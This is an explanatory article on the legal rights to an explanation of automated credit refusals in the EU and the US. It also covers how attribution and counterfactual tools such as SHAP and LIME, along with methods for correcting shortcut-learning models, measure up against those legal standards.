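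Authorities can also demand explanations, and much fuller ones than an applicant can. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, lets the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, order companies to give it access to their AI systems and explain them. The AI Office can fine a company for incorrect or misleading information and impose daily penalties until the company provides complete answers. This power covers systems on very large online platforms, and systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, with several exceptions. National supervisors are largely responsible for financial institutions' systems. The amended Article 77 also allows equality bodies and other fundamental-rights authorities to obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

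### Does Article 86 already apply?

The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It belongs to the same package as the proposed changes to the GDPR but went through much faster. The EU's legislators postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These sections include the duties to supply instructions (Article 13), design for oversight (Article 14) and notify applicants (Article 26).

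The consolidated Article 113 in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms that the Act's general date of application remained 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the omnibus did not postpone. In early October, the unofficial copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*, still gave that date.

On a literal reading, the right has therefore applied since August. Law firms' general advice on the omnibus supports this. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their old dates, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns against assuming a blanket postponement. Legislators went through the Act chapter by chapter and could have added Article 86 to the list of delayed provisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner expected most of the Act's remaining provisions to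 start in August 2026, but they wrote before the omnibus and made their statement subject to it.

The opposing argument is that Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk is Article 6(2), in Section 1 of Chapter III. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the postponement covers the classification rules as well as the duties that depend on them. If no rule yet classifies the lender's system as high-risk, the woman's right under Article 86 does not yet apply to it. Article 86 does name Annex III directly, and the annex already exists, but the wording "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III" seems to require both the listing and the classification.

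A provision on older systems makes the right to an explanation even harder to use today. Under the amended Article 111(2), "this Regulation" applies to operators of a high-risk system that was in service before the start date of Chapter III only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Deployers count as operators. SRD Rechtsanwälte take the date to be 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Every credit model in use today entered service before then, so it appears that no private lender owes an Article 86 explanation yet, whatever the general date of application. SRD describe the provision more narrowly, as relief from the "high-risk obligations", and an applicant could argue that her right to an explanation is not one of those. However, Article 111(2) refers to the whole regulation, which counts against this argument.

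Article 86 probably applies formally without giving an applicant like her anything to enforce against a private lender before December 2027. If the lender keeps the same model, she may have nothing to enforce after that either. Recital 39 allows a company to keep selling copies of an existing type of system as long as the design stays unchanged. Lenders refit credit models as new data arrive, so the outcome will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, whether or not their design changes.

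Enforcement is also at an early stage. When the Future of Privacy Forum updated its timeline this summer, only a few member states, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of their central contact point for the Act. The Commission has published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk and has until August 2027 to finish them. Someone refused a loan in the EU in 2026 should base a request for an explanation on the GDPR and, once it applies, on the national law that implements the Consumer Credit Directive.

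### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Congress amended it in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. This requirement makes it harder for lenders to hide unlawful reasons, and it helps applicants correct errors or improve their chances next time.

The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, now administers. The duty applies when a lender takes "adverse action", such as refusing an application, closing an account or worsening the terms of existing credit. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It can include the reasons in that notice, or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, it has 30 days to answer.

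The statement must be specific and give the principal reasons. Regulation B expressly rejects the answer that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so the lender could not simply tell the woman that she had 50 points and needed 75. It also rejects a reference to "internal standards or policies". In the official commentary on the regulation, the CFPB sets out further rules:

- The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
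- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness will puzzle the applicant. The commentary's example is the age of a car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" and does not have to say that the period was too short.

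The accuracy requirement in United States credit law resembles the CJEU's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied". The American duty is much lighter, however, because the lender must tell the applicant which factors hurt her application but not how it used them.

The lender keeps this duty even when another company supplies the model, according to Federal Financial Analytics' *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, a consultancy's briefing from the time of the CFPB's first circular on algorithms. A lender therefore cannot send an applicant to the credit bureau for the reasons, whereas lenders in Europe could before the SCHUFA judgment. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. According to the commentary on Regulation B, disclosing these factors does not by itself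 satisfy the regulation, because the reasons for a low score may differ from the reasons for a refusal.

### How a score becomes a reason code

Lenders automate these statements with reason codes, a fixed list of numbered phrases such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". For each refused applicant, software measures how much each factor lowered the score and prints the phrases for the few that lowered it most. With a complex model, a developer might use feature attribution to measure each factor's effect. Someone also has to match each input to a phrase, which is difficult when a model uses hundreds of overlapping inputs.

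The commentary describes two acceptable ways of selecting reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below the average used. Other methods are acceptable if they produce results substantially similar to either of these.

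The choice of comparison can change what a lender tells an applicant. No combination of the three facts produces a score between 75 and 79, so the lowest passing score is 80, and everyone with that score has a missed payment but not a low income. For the other comparison, suppose that 30% of all applicants have a low income, 10% have a missed payment, and 10% have both a low income and a short time at their address.

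| Factor | The woman's points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | −10 | 0 | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| Missed payment | −20 | −20 | 0 | −2 | 18 |
| Low income together with short time at address | −20 | 0 | 20 | −2 | 18 |

If the lender compares her with applicants who just passed, her missed payment is not a reason for the refusal, because they had one too. Her notice would list income and length of residence. If the lender compares her with all applicants, the missed payment is tied for the most important reason. Both notices follow methods in the commentary, and both describe the same model and the same refusal. The first explains what separates her from someone who was barely approved, and the second explains what is unusual about her file.

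The commentary's methods also depend on every factor having its own points. That was true of the scorecards lenders used when regulators wrote these rules, but the points in the last row of the table come from a combination of two facts. The lender has no standard phrase for that combination. If it printed "length of residence", the woman might conclude that staying longer at her address would get her the loan, but doing so would bring her only to 70 points.

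### The consumer bureau's circulars on algorithms

The CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which were policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law and did not create new duties. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them. CU Times (2022), a trade publication for credit unions, described the circular as a reminder that the duty applies even when advanced algorithms make the decision. The bureau also concluded that lenders may not use a model that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In a footnote, the bureau observed that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders who rely on them must be able to validate their accuracy.

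The sample forms attached to Regulation B include a checklist of common reasons for adverse credit decisions. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), first issued in September 2023, says that a lender cannot simply tick the closest reason if it is inaccurate or too vague. For example, if an algorithm rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of what he had bought, it would probably need to name the behaviour rather than just cite "purchasing history".

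The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other guidance documents, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* list still showed them as withdrawn in June 2026. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, the bureau reasoned that nobody can claim to have relied on guidance that went beyond the law, and that it should reissue lawful guidance only if this is necessary to reduce the burden of compliance. This reasoning applied to guidance in general, and the bureau did not find that it had misread Regulation B.

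The withdrawal therefore changes less than it might appear to. Under the ECOA itself, a statement of reasons must contain the specific reasons for the action, and there is no exception for complicated models. The main point of the 2023 circular is also in Regulation B, where the appendix with the sample forms says that a lender does not satisfy the rule by ticking the closest factor on the list. An applicant can still sue, and a court can reach the bureau's conclusions from the statute and the regulation.

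Lenders can now defend the quality of their explanations somewhat more easily. The regulation requires reasons to be accurate but does not mention post hoc methods or say how a lender should validate them, and the footnote that addressed this no longer represents the CFPB's position. A lender that does not know why its model refused someone is still breaking the law, but the CFPB is now less likely to challenge a lender that has a plausible list of reasons from an untested tool.

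### The three laws compared

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | ECOA and Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, including a score on which someone else draws strongly | Significant decisions based on a high-risk Annex III system, even if a person takes part | Refusals and other adverse credit decisions, made by any method |
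| Who must explain | The controller, which can be the scoring company | The deployer | The lender |
| When | On request, normally within one month | On request, with no stated deadline | Within 30 days of a completed application, or within 30 days of a request if the notice only offers the reasons |
| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific principal reasons |
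| Form | Concise, intelligible and in plain language | Clear and meaningful | Usually a short written list |

Under Regulation B, the woman's letter might contain only the words "income" and "length of residence". An answer under the GDPR could name a change that would have got her the loan. Under Article 86, she could learn that the loan officer started from a score of 50 and then read her bank statements, and whether the score or the statements counted more. She would have to request either European explanation, but an American lender has to contact her without being asked.

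## Do explanation tools produce what the law asks for?

A lender that uses the three-fact rule can explain a refusal by hand, but one whose model combines hundreds of inputs needs software. Researchers most often propose feature attribution and counterfactual explanation. Developers can apply either method to a model they cannot read, by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. The refused applicant's file is small enough to try both methods by hand, and they give her different explanations for the refusal.

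### Dividing the fifty points

LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a complex model's decision about one applicant by fitting a simple linear model. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, runs them through the complex model, and fits the linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The explanation consists of the linear model's coefficients, one for each input.

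SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", comes from a problem in game theory: how to divide a team's winnings when the members earned them jointly. Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to machine learning by treating the inputs as the team and the model's output as the winnings. The share of input i is

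φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S of inputs that does not contain i. Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the result when only the inputs in S are present. The second bracket is the difference that i makes when it joins the group. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

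For the woman with 50 points, let v(S) be the number of points an applicant loses if she has only the facts in S. There are six orders in which her three facts could join an empty file:

| Order | Low income | Short time at address | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, address, payment | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Income, payment, address | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Address, income, payment | 30 | 0 | 20 |
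| Address, payment, income | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Payment, income, address | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Payment, address, income | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **20** | **10** | **20** |

The three shares add up to the 50 points she lost. The Shapley value splits the 20-point penalty for the combination evenly between income and time at address. The even split is a reasonable convention, but no step in the lender's rule subtracts ten points for a short time at an address.

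Most real models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the results. Someone has to choose those applicants, and this is the choice that changed the woman's list of reasons under Regulation B. Software usually estimates the average over the possible orders of the inputs, because the number of orders grows so fast with the number of inputs.

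### Looking for a change that alters the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed a different kind of explanation, the counterfactual, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Two of them had argued that year that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation, but they suggested that companies could give people counterfactuals anyway. To find one, the software searches for inputs x′ that are as close as possible to the applicant's real inputs x but lead to a different decision. For this lender, it would minimise the distance d(x, x′) subject to a score of at least 75.

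With only three facts, one can test each change. Removing the low income still takes the woman to 80 points and approval, while removing either of the other facts alone leaves her at 70.

The attribution ranks her income and her missed payment equally, yet only one of them would have changed the outcome by itself. These results are compatible because the Shapley values divide up the 50 points she lost without using the threshold of 75, whereas the counterfactual depends on that threshold.

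A reader can easily confuse them. If the woman thought her income's share of 20 meant that a higher income would add 20 points, she would expect a score of 70 and conclude that a better-paid job wouldn't help. In fact she would gain 30 points, because the penalty for the combination would disappear as well. If she were given only the counterfactual, that a higher income would have got her the loan, she might never find out that the missed payment had lowered her score by 20 points.

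Counterfactuals are popular partly because they are easy to produce and read. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that they take little compute and work with any kind of model. Ordinary people can also follow them, since children learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about what might have happened.

### When the methods disagree

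Attribution methods can disagree even about a rule as simple as this one. Suppose LIME runs all eight combinations of the three facts through the lender's formula. If every combination counts equally, its coefficients match the Shapley values. If each altered fact divides a combination's weight by nine, so that the fit depends mostly on files like the woman's, the coefficients change. A developer might also use neither method and instead measure how much the score rises when she removes each fact on its own.

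| Method | Low income | Short time at address | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| LIME, all combinations equal | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| LIME, similar files count more | 28 | 18 | 20 |
| Removing one fact at a time | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Every row is calculated correctly. The methods disagree because the effect of one fact depends on another, and each method handles that dependence differently. Removing one fact at a time counts the combined penalty twice, so the last row adds up to 70 even though she lost only 50. The LIME settings differ in how wide a range around her file they cover.

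Krishna, Han and colleagues named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which compared popular explanation methods on the same predictions and found that they often disagreed. Many of the data scientists they asked relied on rules of thumb to handle the disagreements, because there was no accepted test for which explanation to trust. A lender could check explanations against its formula, but if it can read the formula, it has little need for an explanation tool.

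Familiarity probably decides many of these choices. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reported that by February 2024 the main SHAP package had been downloaded 193 million times, against 1.5 million for the package that runs DiCE, a counterfactual method. Download counts include automated installations and don't record why a package was installed, so they don't show what lenders send to applicants. They do suggest that a developer who needs an explanation will probably have SHAP available. The CJEU's one concrete suggestion, however, was closer to a counterfactual.

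### The outputs compared with the legal standards

The GDPR requires an account of the procedure "actually applied". Shapley values name all three of the applicant's facts, but the tool calculates a share for each, and two of those shares are not penalties that the lender's procedure applies for that fact alone. The counterfactual describes part of the procedure correctly, but it mentions only one of the three facts.

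Attribution suits American credit law better than counterfactuals do, because a lender can take the principal reasons for a refusal from a ranking of the factors behind it. A counterfactual that mentions only income could leave out a missed payment that also counted against the applicant. But a lender that uses SHAP would still have to show that its results are substantially similar to those of one of the two comparisons in the official commentary.

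Neither tool can supply everything Article 86 of the AI Act requires, because software that analyses the model has no information about the loan officer who read the score.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) makes this kind of comparison systematically. A legal expert grouped the Act's provisions by who an explanation is for and what it covers. The research team then translated these groups into technical requirements for faithfulness, robustness and limited complexity, marked each as mandatory, desirable or unspecified, and ranked methods by their potential to comply. Such a ranking can help a lender choose a tool, but it can't establish that a particular letter is lawful, because that also depends on how people use the tool's output.

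The paper distinguishes between algorithms that extract information from a model and methods that perform that second step by organising the information for a reader. In the woman's case, the second step might produce a letter saying that the lender counted her low income and her missed payment against her, that the low income counted more heavily because she had moved recently, and that she would have been approved with a higher income. This letter would meet the GDPR's requirements better than either output does. Whoever writes it has to know about the combined penalty, which no row in the table above shows.

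### Several true counterfactuals, and who chooses

The applicant could change one, two or all three of her facts, which gives seven combinations. Five would have led to approval, and two of those contain no unnecessary change. One is a higher income alone, and the other is a longer stay at her address together with a clean payment record. Each would be a true counterfactual explanation.

Software that counts changes would pick the higher income, because it is a single change. The woman might find the other option much easier, because even if she cannot get a better-paid job, she can stay where she is and wait for the missed payment to drop off her file. Which option is "closest" depends on the measure of distance, and Huang and Grote doubt that any single measure makes sense in every context. The developer who sets up the software usually chooses the measure, long before any particular applicant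 applies.

Much of the research on this choice concerns actionable recourse, or advice about what a person could do to get a better decision next time. Researchers limit the search to facts that people can change, favor fewer and smaller changes, or offer the applicant several options. An applicant can't act on a statement that she would have been approved if she were three years younger, even if it is true.

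Even when an applicant can change the fact an explanation names, the explanation may not give them a plan. Huang and Grote discuss an objection by Karimi and colleagues that counterfactuals treat inputs as independent, although changing one often changes others. A higher income, for example, tends to raise savings. Karimi and colleagues instead look for the action that takes the least effort, using a causal model to predict its further effects. This produces better advice if the causal model is right, but a lender may know much less about cause and effect in its applicants' lives than about what its own model computes. The advice can also go out of date if the lender refits its model before the applicant returns.

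Recourse assumes that the decision was acceptable and that the applicant should adapt to it. Someone contesting a decision assumes the opposite, and usually needs different counterfactuals. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer rejects Kenji, who would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. A system that reports only the smallest change would tell him about the extra year, which helps him plan, but would omit the information he needs most, the counterfactual about race that gives him grounds for a complaint.

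Reporting every counterfactual that might reveal discrimination quickly becomes impractical. A woman from a minority might still be rejected if she were white or if she were a man, but accepted if she were a white man. Finding this out requires testing combinations of changes, and ten yes-or-no characteristics allow 1,023 of them. A party with an interest in the result can also shape the explanations it gives. Huang and Grote propose letting the person put a limited number of her own questions to the model. She could then test changes herself, but she would still have to know which ones might matter.

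### What legal experts made of real explanations

State and colleagues asked legal experts whether the output of such tools satisfied the GDPR. They contacted about thirty experts on the regulation and automated decisions, received nine usable questionnaires, and followed up with six interviews of about half an hour each. The experts took the role of a bank's in-house legal consultant and judged explanations meant for an ordinary customer who was refused credit.

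State and colleagues trained a loan approval model for a fictional bank, using records of loans in southern Germany. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it classified about 81% of the test cases correctly. They then produced four types of explanation, each with a short description. Global SHAP showed which inputs mattered across all customers, and local SHAP showed how much each input contributed to one customer's result. DiCE gave a table of altered applications that the model would have accepted. LORE gave one rule that accounted for the refusal and another that would have led to approval.

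Every expert saw the global explanation and two of the three local ones for two refused customers in turn. The model had correctly predicted that one customer was a high risk, but it was wrong about the other.

Global SHAP did worst. The experts found it unclear and thought it would not help a customer contest the refusal, since it contained nothing about her own case. They were about evenly split on whether local SHAP would let a customer contest the decision, but most considered it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert said that customers could contest a decision "even if they do not understand the explanation", because they would at least know where to ask further questions.

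DiCE was the only method that a majority considered suitable for contesting a decision, and that majority was small. Most of the experts who saw it still thought that an average customer wouldn't understand it and couldn't use it to check whether the decision was lawful. One said it seemed "great to make a customer happy" because it offered ways to improve, but could not see how it would help anyone assess discrimination. Huang and Grote describe this gap between recourse and contestation. Only four experts saw LORE, and their verdicts ranged from "hardly helpful" to clearer than the other methods.

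The experts gave much the same answers whether the model had been right or wrong about the customer. State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR.

The study's nine experts are too few to represent their profession, and State and colleagues do not claim that they do. The study was designed while the AI Act was still a draft, and the experts did not have the CJEU's 2025 ruling to guide them. It also tested something close to raw output. Several experts asked for plain text instead of plots, and one called the explanations "a very good intermediate level before the final product". A well-written letter based on the same results might have done better. Rewriting would help less with the complaint that nobody could check lawfulness from these explanations, because most of the necessary information was missing.

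### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that popular methods cannot, even when they describe the model perfectly. Their argument depends on separating three decisions that a lender might make about the same person:

- With perfect foresight, the lender would approve exactly those applicants who will repay.
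- With perfect statistics, it would approve an applicant if the true probability of repayment, p(x), for people with her facts x exceeded a chosen threshold τ.
- In reality, it approves her if its model's estimate of that probability, based on the facts in its records, exceeds τ.

LIME and counterfactuals describe only the lender's actual decision. To find an error, the applicant has to compare it with one of the other two, and no explanation of the model contains either. Scholars have suggested that applicants can use common sense instead. For example, if LIME showed that asking for a larger loan improved an applicant's chances, she might reasonably suspect a fault in the model.

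Freiesleben and colleagues grant that her intuition may be correct. Suppose the woman with 50 points learns that someone with the same short stay and the same missed payment scored 80 and got the loan, because earning a few euros more put that person just above the line for low income. If two people this similar should receive the same decision, the lender made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake might have been approving the other applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that when a counterfactual conflicts with a correct intuition about similar cases, some nearby decision is wrong, but not necessarily the one being explained. For LIME, they can establish only that an estimated probability is off somewhere nearby, which might not affect any decision.

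Intuitions can also be wrong. A lender may have to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently even if they are otherwise similar, and a very high income can indicate irregular earnings.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence. The simplest is an error in the person's data that would reverse the decision if corrected. The refusal stands if the woman proves that she never missed a payment, but the lender should approve her if she proves that it recorded her income wrongly. She can't tell from the Shapley values which of these corrections would reverse the refusal.

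She could also bring evidence that wasn't in the model's input, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The lender's decision may have been right on the facts it had but wrong once the lender considers the contract.

The third kind is less familiar. A developer who trains a model makes many choices that could reasonably have been different, including the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender trained 100 such models and 30 of them would have approved the woman. Whichever decision is correct for her, at least 30% of the models get it wrong. This is a good reason to review her case, but the figure describes the training procedure and does not establish that her refusal was an error.

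In their reading, the GDPR arguably gives people access to all three kinds of evidence. The case is strongest for correcting data and submitting new facts, since the regulation covers personal data and Article 22(3) lets people express their point of view. It is weaker for disagreement between models. Their argument there relies on recital 71, which tells controllers to minimise the risk of errors, but models the lender never used are not obviously part of the procedure it applied. They concede that training many models would cost money and that letting applicants query a model could expose company secrets.

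Huang and Grote set a lower standard, and explanations do better against it. They ask whether the information shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it justifies reversing the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues also leave out discrimination, where a counterfactual can be most useful. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. He could hardly have made his complaint without claiming that a better test result would have got him an interview. That claim was not enough, because he also had to connect his result to his illness and show that the illness was irrelevant to the work.

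### Reasons that a person can contest

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) makes the strongest legal criticism of these tools. Górski calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction", because a company that sends them formally complies with its duty to explain while the customer learns nothing she can use. He argues that developers built these methods for their own work and that companies then passed the results on to people with different needs. He cites his earlier research, in which lawyers were unsure what to make of passages that a tool had highlighted as important. Those lawyers were looking at legal texts, so the research supports his point about unfamiliar formats better than his conclusion about consumer credit.

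Górski wants a lender to justify its decision as a judge does, by setting out the facts, the rules that apply and an argument that connects them. He is not asking companies to disclose more of the computation, just as nobody expects a judge to describe the firing of her neurons or the order in which thoughts occurred to her. He also compares the lender's use of a score to a court's use of an expert witness. A Polish court may rely on an expert's report, but it cannot justify its judgment merely by saying that the expert had decided the matter. A bank that relies on a score should likewise have to give its own reasons.

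The CJEU did not ask for a full account of the model, and a short statement that leaves out most of the computation can still let a person contest the decision. This answers the common complaint that explanation tools describe only part of what a complex model does. Górski finds further support in the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires an explanation of the assessment's significance and effects as well as its logic. Some courts have required less. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal, for example, required only the overall weights of the factors, not their effect in the individual case, but it ruled in 2023, before the CJEU's judgment on the phone contract.

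The weakness of Górski's proposal is that people can justify a decision with reasons that played no part in it. A bank could write the woman a persuasive letter about her missed payment and the importance of responsible lending, and every sentence might be true, but the letter would still mislead her if her income had decided the outcome. The CJEU's words "actually applied" rule out such a letter, so a lender that gives reasons must also know what its model did. For a complex model, it will need the same technical tools to find out. Górski accepts this internal use of the tools but objects to sending their output to the customer as though it were the explanation.

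According to SmarterArticles' blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the literature meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so.

Górski suggests that a language model could eventually write the justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools. He acknowledges that such models invent facts, and proposes constraining them with explicit rules about common credit cases and how the scoring system works. For the woman's refusal, those rules would have to include the combined penalty for low income and a recent move. Otherwise, the letter could be fluent but give her the wrong reason.

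## How can an explanation be used to correct a predictive model?

Developers can also use explanations to correct a model. An explanation shows what the model relies on, a person judges that this is a mistake, and the developer changes the model. The training algorithm cannot make that judgement from its data alone, because a false cue predicts the right answer in those data as well as a genuine cue does, even though it has no real connection with the task.

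Suppose a loan officer reads the lender's formula and objects to the 20-point penalty for a low income combined with a short time at the address. Most of the records behind it, she explains, come from a town where a factory closed, and many poorer tenants moved house and then defaulted. The developer deletes the term, which leaves

score = 100 − 10A − 20C.

The woman with 50 points now has 70, and the lender still refuses her. An applicant with a low income and a recent move but no missed payment goes from 70 to 90 and gets the loan.

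Removing the address from the data and refitting the rule to the same records would have been riskier. The defaults from the factory town would still be in the data, and the algorithm would attribute them to low income. If half of the low-income applicants had moved recently, and missed payments were equally common in both halves, the new rule would subtract about 20 points for a low income instead of 10. Low-income applicants who had never moved would lose the extra points because of a pattern that the developer thought she had removed.

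### The asthma patients and the horse photographs

In the 2015 pneumonia case, Caruana and his co-authors used a generalised additive model, which let them see that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Such a model sums a separate term for each input, and sometimes terms for pairs of inputs. A developer can therefore set the asthma term to zero, or replace it with a value that doctors consider right, without changing the other terms.

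Choosing the new value is harder than deleting the old one. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) points out that pneumonia patients with asthma are at greater medical risk. Setting the value to zero would treat asthma as irrelevant, which is safer than treating it as protective but still wrong. The records can't supply the correct value, because they show how these patients fared with better care, not how they would have fared without it.

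Nobody can edit an image classifier this way, because no single weight represents a recognisable thing in the picture. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues described a classifier that recognised horses partly by a source tag, a line of text in the corner of many horse photographs. They called such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

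Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), makes a heat map of the important pixels in every image and clusters the maps. A person then judges whether each cluster shows a sensible way of recognising the object. Clustering matters because a few heat maps can easily mislead. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that a model's explanations may look valid on images that lack the false cue.

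Lapuschkin and colleagues recommended caution but offered no way to correct the classifier, according to *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020). Schramowski's team later tried to provide one.

### A penalty for the wrong reasons

Ross and colleagues had by then proposed a way to correct a neural network during training. A person marks the inputs that should not matter, and the training algorithm penalises the network for being sensitive to them. The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

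L = −Σᵢ Σₖ yᵢₖ log ŷᵢₖ + λ₁ Σᵢ Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ · ∂/∂xᵢⱼ Σₖ log ŷᵢₖ)² + λ₂ Σₘ θₘ².

Here i runs over the training cases, j over the inputs, k over the possible answers and m over the network's weights.

- The usual prediction error is −Σᵢ Σₖ yᵢₖ log ŷᵢₖ. The value yᵢₖ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, and ŷᵢₖ is the probability that the network gives to answer k. The error is small when the network gives the correct answer a high probability.
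- The penalty on wrong reasons begins with λ₁. The derivative measures how much the logarithms of the network's probabilities would change if input xᵢⱼ changed slightly. Aᵢⱼ is 1 where a person has marked the input as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, so unmarked inputs add nothing.
- The last term, with λ₂, discourages large weights in general and is standard in machine learning.

For a logistic regression that predicts whether a borrower will repay, the derivative is w(1 − 2ŷ), where w is the weight on the marked input and ŷ is the predicted probability of repayment. With w = 2 and ŷ = 0.9, the derivative is −1.6 and its square is 2.56. If the model could make the same prediction with half that weight by relying more on other inputs, the square would fall to 0.64. Training therefore favours models that rely less on the marked input, if the other inputs are enough to reach the right answers.

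Ross and colleagues penalise sensitivity to irrelevant inputs but do not reward sensitivity to relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large that sensitivity should be. The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is also hard to choose. Developers normally tune such settings on held-back data, but if those data contain the same false cue, a model that exploits it will score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the prediction error are about equally large. If λ₁ is much too high, training reduces the penalty at the expense of prediction error, and the network does no better than guessing.

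Ross and colleagues tested the method on data in which they had planted false cues. In one experiment they added a grey square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that scored 96% on the ordinary digits scored only 55% on these test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant and trained with the penalty, accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

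In another experiment, they attached measurements of iris flowers to medical records of breast tumours, so that either set of numbers could predict the label. Without the penalty, average accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. With the penalty, removing them made almost no difference.

People don't need to mark inputs in every example. On small artificial images with two equally valid rules, the network always learned the same rule, and marking about 1,000 images (5% of the set) was enough to switch it to the other. Fifty marked images were enough if every training step included some of them. Marking is harder when individual inputs mean little to a person, as with pixels in photographs where the cue appears in different places.

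Ross and colleagues also tried working without marks. They trained a network, then trained another with a penalty for sensitivity to the inputs that had most affected the first, and repeated the process. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already matched the ordinary accuracy. The procedure yields several accurate models that rely on different inputs, and an expert still has to pick the one with acceptable reasons.

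### Correcting the model in conversation

Marking irrelevant inputs in advance assumes that someone already knows what the model will get wrong. In explanatory interactive learning, which Teso and Kersting introduced in 2019 and developed further with Schramowski and colleagues, a person responds to the model's explanations as training proceeds:

1. The software picks a case and shows the person the model's prediction, with an explanation from a tool such as LIME.
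2. If the prediction is wrong, she gives the right answer. If it is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, she marks that part.
3. The software turns her marks into new training data or into a penalty like that of Ross and colleagues, and retrains the model.
4. The cycle repeats until the model is good enough or she runs out of time.

The new training data are counterexamples: copies of the case with the same label but with the irrelevant part randomised or replaced. If the loan officer rejected the address as a reason, the software would add copies of the applicant's file with different lengths of residence and the same outcome. Length of residence would then predict the outcome less well, so the retrained model would tend to rely on it less. This method works with any kind of model, whereas the penalty works only if the software can compute the model's derivatives.

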